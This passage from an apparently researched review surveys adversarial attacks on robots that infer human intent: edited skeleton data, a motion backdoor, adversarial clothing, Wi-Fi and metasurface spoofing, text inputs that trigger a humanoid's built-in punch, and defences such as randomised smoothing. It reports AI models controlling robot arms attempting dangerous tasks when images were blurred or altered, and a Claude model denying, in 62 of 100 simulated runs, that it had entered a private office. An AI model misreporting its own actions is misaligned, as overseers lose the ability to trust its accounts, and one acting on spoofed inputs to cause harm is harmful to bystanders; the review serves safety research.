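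One attack seemed to work even under the stricter rules. In 72 per cent of cases, it sent the car into a collision that the model did not forecast. But it moved the observed path by only 2 to 3 centimetres on average, and the forecast stayed about as close to the original path as without an attack. The collision came mainly from what the driver did after the forecast, in the remaining 1.2 seconds. No forecasting model can rule out a late swerve, so the result reflects the limits of forecasting more than the effect of adversarial perturbations. The same problem arises when a worker suddenly reaches across a robot arm's path.

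The objection clearly applies to S-ATTack, where smoothing alone removed some of the effect. It applies less to the attack by Duan and colleagues, which penalises changes in acceleration, and hardly at all to BadHMP, which uses real movement. A filter would also be harder to tune for a hand than for a car, because people can jerk a hand very quickly even when there is no attack.

### What happens when a planner uses the forecast

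Schumann and colleagues took the idea of altering a driver's controls from *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which had already limited its attack to paths a car could drive. *AdvDO* used nuScenes, a collection of urban driving recordings that give a position only every half-second, too coarse to calculate acceleration reliably. It therefore first reconstructs a denser path through those positions, then alters the controls that would produce that path. The attack raised the average error of Trajectron++ from 1.88 to 3.20 metres, and that of a second model, AgentFormer, from 1.83 to 3.39 metres.

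Cao and colleagues then passed the forecasts to two planners that steered a simulated car. One followed fixed rules and kept the car in the middle of its lane. The other used model predictive control, which repeatedly searches for the best way to drive the next short stretch.

| Outcome in 150 scenes | One plan for 6 seconds | New plan every half-second |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
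| Collisions, model predictive control | 10 | 7 |
| Left the road, model predictive control | 43 | 23 |

Only the right-hand column reports a closed-loop test, in which the car's movement affects its next decision. Replanning prevented more than half of the rule-based planner's collisions, even though the attack in this test was designed to corrupt several forecasts in a row. The remaining crashes show that a bad forecast can lead a planner to cause a collision, at least in simulation.

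The collision counts are hard to interpret as a measure of risk because Cao and colleagues don't compare them with the number of collisions the same planners had without an attack. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react. In one example, the attack made the simulated car stop and another car hit it from behind, though a real driver might have braked.

None of these five studies tested an attack in a closed loop with a robot arm or an indoor mobile robot, and results from cars may not carry over to either. A pedestrian can stop suddenly or step sideways, so limits based on steering don't apply. An arm that replans many times a second would replace a bad forecast sooner than the simulated car did, but it may have only centimetres of clearance. Feeding the altered skeletons of Duan and colleagues to an arm's planner, and recording how close the arm came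 to the person, would show whether their 20-centimetre errors lead to contact.

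## Whether an attacker can reach the robot's sensors

Zheng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Koren and colleagues all altered skeletons in stored recordings. To do the same to a working robot, an attacker would need access to its software or data connection. Without that access, the attacker would have to make the robot's sensor or pose estimator report a false pose.

Attackers with software access usually have easier ways to misuse a robot, as the hacked Unitree humanoids showed, so adversarial attacks matter most if they also work without that access. An attacker without it can use printed clothes to hide a person from a camera, or alter Wi-Fi signals to make a sensing system mislabel an activity. But researchers don't seem to have made a camera-based system mistake one human movement for another by physical means.

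### Acting out a computed movement

Zheng and colleagues wanted altered movements that people would not notice and that an actor could reproduce in front of a real system. Their limits on bone lengths, joint angles and speed serve both aims. But they measured their success rates on edited recordings, and no published experiment appears to have had a person act out a computed perturbation in front of a real sensor.

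Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a physical attack when they rendered altered skeletons as video and ran a pose estimator on the video. The attack lost much of its effect, even though the rendered figure reproduced the altered movement exactly, which no actor could do.

The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose also provides some indirect evidence that a perturbation may stop working when a person acts it out. They add random noise to every joint and smooth each joint's path over five or seven frames, which restores the correct label in most cases. An actor's imprecision, the sensor's error and the robot's own filter would disturb a perturbation in a similar way. The comparison isn't exact, because a performer's errors are probably larger and less random than added noise. An attacker could also search for a movement that tolerates such errors, much as designers of adversarial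 clothing allow for a pattern that sits slightly out of place.

The performer would usually also lack the model's parameters. Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations on one copy of the HCN network and tried them on another, where the perturbations succeeded only about a quarter of the time, even with looser limits on the body. If half of the successful ones still worked when a person performed them, the attack would work about one time in eight.

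A backdoor such as BadHMP looks more promising for an attacker who acts out movements in front of the robot, because its trigger is a movement that a real person once made. However, Xu and colleagues did not test whether imitating that movement would activate the backdoor.

### Clothes that hide their wearer

Many camera-based systems have to find a person before they can interpret what the person is doing. Adversarial clothing is printed with a pattern computed to stop a person detector from finding the wearer. The wearer can move normally and never has to touch the robot. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) describes an early version, tested on people crouching, sitting and running on the spot. The shirt worked much less well once the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera, because part of the pattern was out of view.

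Later designs cover more of the body. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two actors turning in a circle. A common detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the wearer in 96 per cent of frames. The same clothes still worked in at least 65 per cent of frames against each of nine published defences, tested one at a time. When the wearer faced the camera from 4 metres away, the figure was above 80 per cent against every defence. The clothes worked least well from the side, where the camera saw less of the pattern.

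How well the clothes work depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. One of the nine defences trains the detector on attacked images, and the results against it varied widely:

| Detector the clothes were designed to fool | Success on the undefended detector | Success on the detector trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 5% |
| Trained on attacked images | 68% | 77% |
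| Three versions at once | 96% | 65% |

An attacker who prepares for the wrong version of a detector may therefore be detected almost all the time. Designing against several versions at once reduces that risk, but the attacker still has to guess roughly which detector the robot uses. The study was also small, with only two actors, both in their twenties and at least 178 centimetres tall. Zhang and colleagues did not try to disguise the pattern, so a human guard might well notice it.

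Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, addressed the problem of appearance with a pattern that resembles ordinary military camouflage. In physical tests, clothes with this pattern hid the wearer more than 90 per cent of the time at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper's headline average of 86.2 per cent comes from computer-generated images. So do its results on distance, in which success fell from 96 per cent at 3 metres, already far outside handshake range, to 61 per cent at 9 metres.

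Hiding from a robot's detector is different from making the robot misread a movement. If the detector misses a visitor, the robot has no skeleton to interpret, so it can't mistake a kick for a wave, but it may behave as if nobody there wanted anything.

The MIRA intent detector responds only after seven positive frames in a row. If clothing hid a visitor in 65 per cent of frames, and each frame were independent of the others, the chance of the visitor being visible in seven given consecutive frames would be about 1 in 1,600. Real frames are not independent, because someone who turns side-on may stay visible for a second or more. Such clothes could still keep the robot quiet for much of an encounter, but they could not make it greet someone who was walking past.

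### Moving the joints that a pose estimator reports

To make a robot misread a movement, a pattern printed on clothing would have to leave the wearer detectable and shift the estimated joints in the direction the attacker wants. It would have to keep doing so from frame to frame as the fabric folds and the body turns. Published studies of physical attacks on cameras seem to measure only whether the detector misses the person.

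*Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) came close to a useful test. Participants wore a printed long-sleeved T-shirt in a lobby, in a hallway, in a wood and on a lawn, and held four postures, including a wave. The researchers filmed each posture for 30 seconds and counted the frames in which the detector found nobody. They were studying detection, so they did not report whether an action recogniser would still have recognised the wave in the frames where the detector found the person.

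The clothing studies may already contain some misread poses. Zhang and colleagues counted a frame as a success if the detector drew no confident rectangle that matched the wearer's true position well enough. A frame with a rectangle around only the wearer's legs would therefore count as a success. On a robot like MIRA, which records body points relative to such a rectangle, this could distort the visitor's pose rather than hide the visitor. Running a pose estimator on the same videos would show how often this happens and whether the distorted pose ever resembles a different action.

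### Changing what a radio sensor measures

Some robots also sense people by radio. Chen, Li and Chen (2023) include robots among the uses of millimetre-wave radar, which can measure distance, angle and speed through smoke and fog. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, explain how a common type works. The radar sends a signal whose frequency rises steadily, and compares each echo with the signal it is sending when the echo arrives. The difference between the two frequencies gives the distance $d$:

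$$f_{IF} = S\tau = \frac{2dS}{c}$$

Here $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises, $\tau$ is the delay of the echo and $c$ is the speed of light. An echo from a hand 2.4 metres away arrives after 16 nanoseconds, and an extra delay of one nanosecond would make the hand appear 15 centimetres further away. To shift its apparent position by 3 centimetres, an attacker would need to control the delay to within a fifth of a nanosecond and separate the hand's echo from the rest of the body's. Faking or hiding a whole person doesn't require that separation.

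Research on radar that recognises human movement has some of the same gap as the skeleton research. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) reports white-box and black-box attacks that fooled radar gesture recognition by altering the model's input data. In one extreme case, the attack changed only the padding, the filler frames that bring recordings to a common length. Software adds those frames, so nobody standing in front of the radar could alter them. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) studies physical backdoors, which require an attacker to corrupt the model first.

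The physical evidence is better for Wi-Fi, which can also sense movement because a moving body changes how signals reach the receiver. A Wi-Fi packet contains pilot symbols with known values, which the receiver uses to work out how the room has changed the signal. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing* describes an attack that slightly alters these symbols at the transmitter, so the receiver treats the alteration as an effect of the room. In tests with 35 participants over three months, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time against activity recognition and 84 per cent against a system that identifies users.

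The researchers designed the perturbation to work across different signals and noise levels. This makes it better suited to a live attack than the method of Koren and colleagues, who had to compute a new perturbation for each complete recording. But the attacker must control the transmitter, which might be the router in the room.

*WiAdv* (2022) reports an average success rate above 70 per cent against Widar3.0, a Wi-Fi gesture recogniser, in realistic settings. Its black-box attack does not depend on the recogniser's parameters. These two studies come closest to a physical version of the skeleton attacks, which alter recordings. But both targeted Wi-Fi sensing systems, not robots, and their attacks would not affect a robot that reads people through a camera.

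Acoustic sensing, which measures the surroundings with sound, can be attacked from much further away. Zhang and Cui used smartphones and cheap laser hardware to inject false signals into it, and they report an average success rate of 96 per cent, even at 50 metres. None of the intent models described above uses sound, so this result is better evidence that sensors in general are vulnerable than that a robot can be made to misread movement.

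### Replaying a person who is not there

A radio attacker can also invent a person. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used a metasurface, a flat panel of small reflectors that electronics can switch between two states. Theirs had 256 reflectors and measured 36 by 25 centimetres. With the panel in place, the receiver's measurement $H$ has three parts:

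$$H = H_{\text{static}} + H_{\text{event}} + H_{\text{meta}}$$

The static part of the received signal comes from the direct signal and from reflections off walls and furniture, the event part from a moving person, and the last part from the panel. The attacker records a real movement, such as a wave, and then switches the panel so that its reflections imitate those of the person, who is no longer there.

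The panel tries to reproduce the signal of another event, so a perfect copy would fool even a perfect recogniser. An adversarial perturbation instead stays close to the true signal and exploits a weakness in the model. An earlier attack called RISiren imitated human activity more crudely, by switching a panel abruptly between settings. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025) showed that a defender with a second panel could detect those jumps and cancel them. The replay by Kortz and colleagues follows the natural variation of a recorded movement, which makes it harder to detect.

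They tested the replay on a recogniser for five activities (clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving), using two ordinary Wi-Fi devices:

| Signal given to the recogniser | Labelled as intended |
|---|---|
| Genuine movement | 92% |
| Replay, prepared with an antenna hidden in the same room | 58% |
| Replay, prepared in a copy of the room | 34% |
| Replay with its frames in random order | 19 to 21% |

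Guessing would score 20 per cent, so the 58 per cent is a clear effect, but the 34 per cent is less convincing because results varied widely between test rounds. The copied room was part of the problem, since the recogniser correctly labelled only 47 per cent of the genuine movements recorded there. It labelled most of the failed replays as clapping or walking, so the attacker has limited control over which activity the system reports.

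The attack also depends on conditions that a mobile robot would often break. Someone has to place the panel near the sensing devices (in the laboratory it stood 20 centimetres from the transmitter), and the surroundings have to stay still after the attacker measures them. Learning the panel's effect from scratch took about 30,000 measurements, though fewer than 1,000 were enough to adjust to a small change in the set-up. A robot that carries its own receiver changes the signal paths every time it moves. An attacker who can keep observing the signal can update the panel's settings, but would have to do so continually.

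In another test, the panel imitated an object's reflections well enough to stay recognisable while it moved over 44 centimetres. The objects were two pieces of cardboard with metal tape on them and a metal reflector, all much simpler than a person.

Kortz and colleagues also assume that there is no real movement during the attack. Their panel makes an empty room appear to contain someone waving, but they did not test whether it could make a real visitor's handshake look like a punch. Panels can hide real people, though. The panel in *RIStealth* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) cut a Wi-Fi intrusion detector's success rate from 95.1 to 16.4 per cent.

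### Who would use these routes

Physical tests support the kind of attack an intruder would want, one that makes a guard robot ignore them. The intruder could wear adversarial clothing without entering the building beforehand, and designs that resemble camouflage would attract less attention than a bright pattern. They would still need a good idea of which detector the robot uses. If the robot relied on Wi-Fi sensing, the intruder could use a panel instead, but would have to install it on an earlier visit. Koren and colleagues imagine intruders who alter their punches so that the guard offers a handshake, but no physical tests support attacks that rely on altered movements.

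Pranksters have less to gain and would probably prepare less. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which people, especially children, behaved adversarially or even abusively towards robots. The researchers also asked 25 people to make a simulated robot arm drop objects. Some participants immediately pulled an object in a direction in which the arm's grip was weak, and one switched direction after the arm had learned to resist the first pull. They used force, not deception, but a prankster in front of a reception robot could also try something, watch the result and adjust.

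MIRA would make this easy, because its display turns green when it infers interest. A prankster who copied the label-only search of Diao and colleagues might need 500 or more attempts, which would take at least 25 minutes at three seconds each. They would also have to make tiny changes in movement accurately every time. Walking past in different ways would probably work sooner, since even without an attack the detector sometimes responds to people who don't want its attention.

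Someone tampering with a care robot is in a much stronger position. A relative, a member of staff or a resident may have hours alone with the robot, know the layout of the room and be able to replace the router, which meets most of the conditions for the Wi-Fi attacks. A resident might do this only to get some privacy. *MetaHeart* (2025) describes a panel built to protect privacy, which sends a false heartbeat to a monitoring radar and can make an absent person seem present.

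In care settings, a false reading can matter even if it has nothing to do with intent. Kortz and colleagues used a panel to replay the breathing of a person who took ten breaths a minute, and three published Wi-Fi methods reported rates within 0.2 breaths a minute of that. The panel imitated breathing where there was none, so the test doesn't show that it could hide a change in a real resident's breathing.

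An attacker who can open the robot or reach its data connection can also edit the skeleton data directly, without acting anything out or tricking a sensor.

| Route | Access needed | Tested in the physical world? | Effect on the inferred intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited skeleton data | The robot's software or data connection, and usually the model's parameters | No, only on recordings | Chosen label or reaction, or a wrong forecast |
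| Performed movement | A view of the sensor, and a model on which to compute the movement | No published test apparent | Unknown outside recordings |
| Planted fault with a trigger movement | A way to supply training data, and later someone to make the movement | No, BadHMP's trigger was pasted into recordings | Chosen forecast |
| Clothing that hides the wearer | A good guess at the detector | Yes, 65 to 98% of frames with one set of clothes, depending on the detector's defence | Person missed, so no intent inferred |
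| Pattern that shifts estimated joints | A good guess at the pose estimator | No published test apparent | Unknown |
| Altered Wi-Fi packets | Control of the transmitter | Yes, 90% success, without a robot | Wrong activity |
| Adversarial Wi-Fi signals | Radio equipment within range | Yes, over 70% success, without a robot | Wrong gesture |
| Metasurface replay | A panel near the devices and a still room | Yes, 34 to 58% success, without a robot | Activity reported where nobody is moving |
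| Metasurface concealment | A panel in the monitored space | Yes, detection fell from 95 to 16%, without a robot | Person missed, so no intent inferred |

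## Whether a misreading leads to injury

Suppose one of these routes works, and a humanoid mistakes a visitor's outstretched hand for an attack. The robot will injure the visitor only if it has a harmful response available, its software selects that response, its safety checks allow it, and its motors carry it out with enough speed or force. Some errors need fewer steps to cause harm, because a robot that overlooks a person's fall harms them by failing to respond.

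In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that perception errors grow as they pass through a robot's software, leading to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions. But when they match attacks to real-world dangers, they mention injury to people only for attacks on the robot's actions and interactions. For attacks on perception, they list failures such as wrong recognition and failed navigation.

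### What the robot is able to do

The humanoid that Shibata and colleagues trained has five friendly skills, so the worst it could do after misreading a handshake is probably to give an unwanted hug. That could hurt a frail person, but it is less dangerous than a punch. Anthropic found that today's leading general-purpose AI models cannot control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, a controller that handles the movement. Models that had to drive a robot's joints directly mostly failed. For now, a deceived humanoid can therefore do little beyond what its makers built in.

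Some makers build dangerous movements into their robots. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial robots, including Unitree's G1 humanoid and its four-legged Go2. The G1's built-in actions include a straight punch. A reception or care robot doesn't need this action, and deleting it would be an easy way to prevent the worst response to a misreading.

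Useful skills are harder to delete. A kitchen robot, for example, needs to be able to use a knife. The founders of RoboCurve, a company that tests how well robots do real-world jobs, note in their launch post on Y Combinator that robots in demonstration videos can both cut carrots and do karate kicks.

According to Epoch AI, the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripts. A scripted arm can hit someone who walks into its path, but it doesn't try to infer what people intend, so misleading movements can't make it misread them. The risk of injury from a misreading applies to the newer arms that forecast where a worker's hand will go.

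### How the robot chooses a response

On the robots that Huang and colleagues tested, a large language model works out what the user wants, and a smaller system turns its answer into a movement. Huang and colleagues write $I_U$ for the intent the user expressed, $I_L$ for the intent the large model inferred, and $I_S$ for the intent the smaller system acted on. The robot behaves properly when all three agree:

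$$I_U = I_L = I_S$$

Sometimes the large model misinterprets the user's intent. A user who only mentions a street can set the robot walking, and a remark about music can make it dance. In other cases the large model interprets the request correctly, but the smaller system treats part of the large model's written answer as a command. A harmless request made the G1 throw its punch in this way. The smaller system can rely on matching patterns in the text, which doesn't reliably distinguish a mention of an action from an instruction to perform it.

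Huang and colleagues built an automated tester to find such failures. It talked to the robots as an ordinary user would, without access to their software. Across 133,400 runs, it looked for inputs that set off actions without an explicit command. On the G1, it triggered 94.1 per cent of the available actions. Some triggers for the AgiBot X2, another of the four robots, worked every time the team repeated them.

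These figures show that a wrong inference in this kind of software can trigger almost any action the robot can perform, including a punch, so a developer can't assume that a misreading will produce a mild action. The figures come from a deliberate search, so they don't measure how often a normal conversation would end in a punch. The inputs were also words, not movements.

### Checks that use the same images

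The tested robots had safety checks. When a user directly asked for an excessive movement, the large model reduced it to a safe value. But the robot acted on the same excessive value when it appeared in text that the model didn't regard as a command. The Go2 also performed a jump that should have required confirmation.

Other checks rely on the robot's cameras. Google DeepMind says its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model can identify hazards, refuse dangerous instructions and change its route when people are nearby, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. Such checks can only be as good as the images they receive. In November 2026, RoboCurve published RoboSpoof, a test of what happens when the images are bad.

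In the experiment Arab48 describes, five models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) each controlled a pair of robot arms and watched the scene through three low-resolution cameras. The team gave them five dangerous tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two hazardous chemicals, and pouring a drink that was really bleach. Each model got each task 12 times with unaltered images, 12 times with images blurred as if by an unclear lens, and 12 times with images the team had altered with AI. The AI alterations turned the doll into an apple and the toaster into a cooking pot, and made the chemicals' labels look like those of ordinary drinks.

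ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the counts:

| Images the model saw | Trials | Attempts at the dangerous task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 300 | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 300 | 263 | 88% |
| Altered | 300 | 291 | 97% |

The 97 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds. A model that mistakes the object on the table for an apple has no reason to refuse an order to stab it, so its judgement may be fine even though its perception is wrong.

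The result for blurred images is more worrying because the blur only hid information. A cautious system would have asked for a clearer view, but these models mostly went ahead. An attacker can also blur an image without knowing anything about the model or computing a perturbation. Grease on a lens might have a similar effect, although RoboCurve edited the video rather than testing a dirty lens.

ASCII.jp points out that the team gave the dangerous orders, so the models didn't start these tasks on their own. A socially aware robot might not need an order, because it acts on what it infers. If it mistakes a handshake for an attack, a check that uses the same skeleton data will make the same mistake and may accept a defensive blow as reasonable. RoboSpoof didn't test that case, but the weakness is the same, because the robot and its check rely on the same false data.

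### Trying to do harm and managing it

RoboSpoof's published figures count only attempts. RoboHarm, an earlier RoboCurve test from September 2026, also recorded how many attempts succeeded. It used unaltered images and five similar tasks, such as stabbing a doll and putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports the results. The 97 per cent in its title is unrelated to RoboSpoof's figure for altered images.

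| Model | Trials | Attempted | Completed | Completed, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 71 | 6 | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 80 | 34 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 97 | 60 | 61.9% |

Clumsiness prevented a lot of harm in these tests. MolmoAct2, a model built for robots, cannot refuse in words, but it was the safest of the three because it was bad at the tasks. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* concludes that a robot that gets better at following instructions may also get better at following harmful ones. Overheating arms also prevented some harm by ending 25 of the 300 trials.

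The two frontier models attempted 177 of 200 tasks with true images in RoboHarm, compared with 81 of 300 for the five models in RoboSpoof. Arab48's account suggests that the RoboSpoof models had instructions not to carry out harmful tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is rough. If the instructions helped, blurring the images undid most of their effect.

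RoboHarm is a small test, with one wording and one scene per task. Claude refused the order to stab a doll all 20 times and never refused any other task. The doll was the only human-like target, but the order was also the only one that named a violent act, so it is unclear which of these made Claude refuse.

Speed also matters. In the 19 doll trials that Astra didn't refuse, it typically took 107 seconds and consulted the model 15 times, or about once every seven seconds. It completed 17 of them, but the doll couldn't move away. An adult would have walked away long before the knife arrived, unless they were asleep or unable to leave a bed.

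A built-in punch removes that delay because the controller runs the whole movement once the software selects it. A fist that covers half a metre at 2 metres per second arrives in a quarter of a second, about the time a person needs to start reacting. Doubling its speed would quadruple its energy. Huang and colleagues established that the G1 performs the punch, but not how hard it lands. *Time to Get Paranoid About Androids?*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, offers anecdotal evidence on force. It describes a Shanghai demonstration in which Darknavy hacked a humanoid and made it punch a mannequin to the ground. Mannequins are light and don't brace themselves, so this is weak evidence about what would happen to an adult, though perhaps stronger for a child or someone unsteady on their feet.

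### Five kinds of error on three kinds of robot

The harm depends on which mistake the robot makes and what its job is. The cases in this table are hypothetical. The factory arm is a newer type that responds to people.

| Error | Care robot | Factory arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly act read as hostile | A resident reaches out to steady herself, the robot backs away and she falls | A worker takes hold of a part the arm is offering, and the arm snatches it back | A visitor offers a hand and the robot punches |
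| Hostile act read as friendly | A visitor drags a resident by the arm, and the robot takes it for help with walking and alerts nobody | Someone shoves the arm towards a colleague, and it follows the push as if a worker were guiding it | A guard robot shakes hands with an intruder |
| Approach not registered | The robot turns into a resident who has come up behind it | A worker leans in for a dropped bolt, and the arm keeps its full speed | The robot walks into a child while carrying a box |
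| Fall or call for help missed | A resident slides to the floor, and the robot records that she sat down | A worker with a trapped sleeve waves for help, and the arm carries on | A shopper collapses, and the robot goes on greeting customers |
| Person expected where they are not | The robot waits in the corridor with medicine for a resident who is still in bed | The arm avoids the forecast position of a hand and hits the real one | The robot steps aside for someone who isn't coming, into the path of someone who is |

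The punch in the top row gets most of the attention, but it can happen only if the robot is able to punch and every other step also goes wrong. It also makes little sense as a physical attack, because the person performing the misleading handshake is the one within reach of the robot's fist. To hurt somebody else this way, the attacker would have to edit the data, plant a fault in the model, or trick the victim into making the movement.

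An attacker gains more when the robot mistakes a hostile act for a friendly one than from the reverse error, because the person making the movement benefits from the mistake. Someone can then be injured without any violent action by the robot, which responds as it would to a friendly act while another person does the harm.

Failing to notice a person is the misreading that leads to injury in the fewest steps. If a care robot misses a resident's fall, checks on its movements and limits on its force don't help, because the harm comes from nobody coming to lift the resident. Printed clothes and metasurface panels, the physical attacks with the best evidence, also cause this kind of error. But the clothes hide the person wearing them, so a trespasser who wears them and steps in front of a moving robot mostly endangers himself. To make a care robot miss someone else's fall, an attacker would have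 to dress the victim in the pattern or install a panel in the room.

The risk of injury from wrongly forecasting a person's movement falls somewhere in between. A factory arm that already moves quickly near people can hit a hand if it mispredicts where the hand will be, even if it has no skill for attacking people and has chosen the right action.

### Harm without a blow

A robot that raises its fist at a resident can terrify her, or make her step back and fall, even if it stops short of her face. She may also refuse to let the robot help her again, which leaves her without help at night if nothing else is available. A test that measured only contact would count this as a success, and none of the skeleton experiments measured fear or lost trust.

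False alarms can have a similar result. If a robot keeps reporting falls that didn't happen, staff will eventually stop hurrying, including when a resident really is on the floor.

Making the robot more cautious doesn't solve this, because a cautious robot can also withhold help. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) examined vision-language models that control robots in forceful tasks with a risk of bodily harm. Safety prompts restored the models' safeguards, but they also blocked forceful actions that would have helped someone. For example, a care robot that refuses to take hold of a resident to avoid bruising her can't get her out of the bath.

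Gentle help can also be dangerous if the robot has misunderstood the scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing. In the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. No attacker was involved, and the danger didn't depend on speed or force. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

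### What has happened to real people

The incidents from 2025 and 2026 that are documented well enough to discuss are few, and most of the accounts are short on causes.

| Event | Reported cause | Traced to an adversarial input? |
|---|---|---|
| A Unitree G1 kicked an engineer, 2025 | Accident during a motion-imitation test | No |
| A robot injured the foot of a colleague of Xu, the Darknavy researcher | "Out of control", with no further cause given | No |
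| A four-legged robot slammed into children at a Beijing conference | None given | No |
| A humanoid swung its fist and rushed at a reporter, December 2025 | Darknavy had taken control of it for a demonstration | No, the team hacked the robot |

None of these cases supports the claim that adversarial movement is already hurting people. That is only modest evidence of safety, because there have been few opportunities for such injuries. Epoch AI lists warehouse picking, delivery and underwater navigation among the tasks robots perform commercially, and none of these depends much on interpreting gestures such as a handshake.

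An attack could also pass for an ordinary malfunction. To recognise one, an investigator would need the camera footage, the skeleton data that the model received and a record of the action it selected. Without the skeleton data, a punch that followed a handshake with edited data would look the same as one caused by a software fault. The robot's own account may also be unreliable. In 62 of 100 runs of one simulation by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

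## Whether recognition and forecasting models can be hardened

A hardened model would still recognise a handshake in perturbed data, so the perturbation would not make the robot respond with a punch. Researchers have tried to harden models by adding noise to the input, training on attacked examples, rounding the coordinates and rejecting skeletons that no human body could produce. Most of these methods make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary movement.

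A fair test of a new defence needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Older attacks may fail only because they were not designed to overcome it. For example, smoothing pedestrians' paths protected the D-Pool model less well once S-ATTack accounted for the smoothing. Several defences for skeleton data also looked much weaker when tested against a better-designed attack.

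### Adding noise and smoothing it out

Zheng and colleagues protect an action recogniser without retraining it:

1. Make 50 copies of the skeleton sequence and add different random noise to the coordinates in each copy.
2. Smooth each joint's path over five or seven neighbouring frames.
3. Run the recogniser on every copy, add up its scores for each label and choose the label with the highest total.

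Random noise can disrupt the coordinated pattern of a perturbation. Smoothing removes more of the perturbation, because a real joint usually moves little between frames.

The team tested the defence on NTU recordings, with either a camera position or people that the networks had not seen in training. These are the results at the lower of two noise levels:

| Network and test | Accuracy with no attack or defence | Defended, attack accepts any wrong label | Defended, attack aims at one label |
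|---|---|---|---|
| HCN, new camera position | 91.1% | 62.0% | 79.4% |
| HCN, new people | 86.5% | 50.6% | 67.1% |
| 2s-AGCN, new camera position | 95.1% | 51.0% | 60.8% |
| 2s-AGCN, new people | 88.5% | 42.1% | 42.2% |

The defence is a real improvement, because without it the attack that accepts any wrong label succeeded every time. Only 6 of the 16 results exceed 60 per cent accuracy, though Zheng and colleagues summarise the defence as achieving over 60 per cent. Only one of the eight results for new people is above that level, which matters for a robot in a public building because it mostly meets strangers.

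These attacks were not adaptive, since the team designed them for the unprotected networks. In *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022) tested the noise defence against 1,000 steps of SMART, the attack that limits visible changes. SMART succeeded on every NTU recording against all four networks. The defence also lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Chang and colleagues adapted SMART to a noise defence, which made the attack much more effective.

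### A guarantee that covers only small changes

Random noise can also support a certified defence, known as randomised smoothing. If a recogniser gives most noisy copies of a recording the same label, a small change to the recording can't overturn that majority. The label is safe as long as the total change stays below this radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

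Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The share of noisy copies that get the most common label is at least $p_A$, and the share that get the runner-up is at most $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1:

$$R = \frac{0.1}{2}\left(1.28 - (-1.28)\right) \approx 0.13$$

The attack by Koren and colleagues could change far more than this. Suppose it alters the depth of 15 joints over 40 frames, or 600 numbers, by up to 0.3 each. The radius limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered recordings, so the largest total change is:

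$$0.3 \times \sqrt{15 \times 40} \approx 7.3$$

That is more than 50 times the certified radius. The comparison is rough because depth in the SBU recordings isn't in metres, but if the full scale covers 4.5 metres, the largest change is about 4.2 metres, more than 30 times the radius. A total change of 0.13 spread evenly over the 600 numbers would allow only 0.005 for each, or 5 millimetres if the coordinates are in metres.

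Because of this gap, the certificate offers no guarantee against most of the changes the attacker could make, although the attack could still fail against a smoothed model. More noise would increase the radius, but certifying a change of 7.3 with the same shares would need a σ of about 5.7 on a depth scale that ends at 7.8, and no recogniser could find a handshake in that much noise. Better agreement between the copies wouldn't close the gap either. Even if all 1,000 copies that Zheng and colleagues use for certification received the same label, the radius at σ = 0.1 would stay below 0.3.

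They had more success defending against attacks that respect the body's limits, which make much smaller changes. After training HCN with the same level of noise, they certified about half of the recordings against a total change of up to 0.5. Their own attack on HCN needed an average change of about 0.3 to produce any wrong label, which is within the certified range, and about 0.65 to produce a chosen one, which is outside it. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings by 10 to 20 per cent.

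No attack within the certified radius can change the label, even if the attacker fully understands the defence, apart from a small risk of statistical error in estimating the shares. The other defences in this section offer no such guarantee.

### Training on attacked movements

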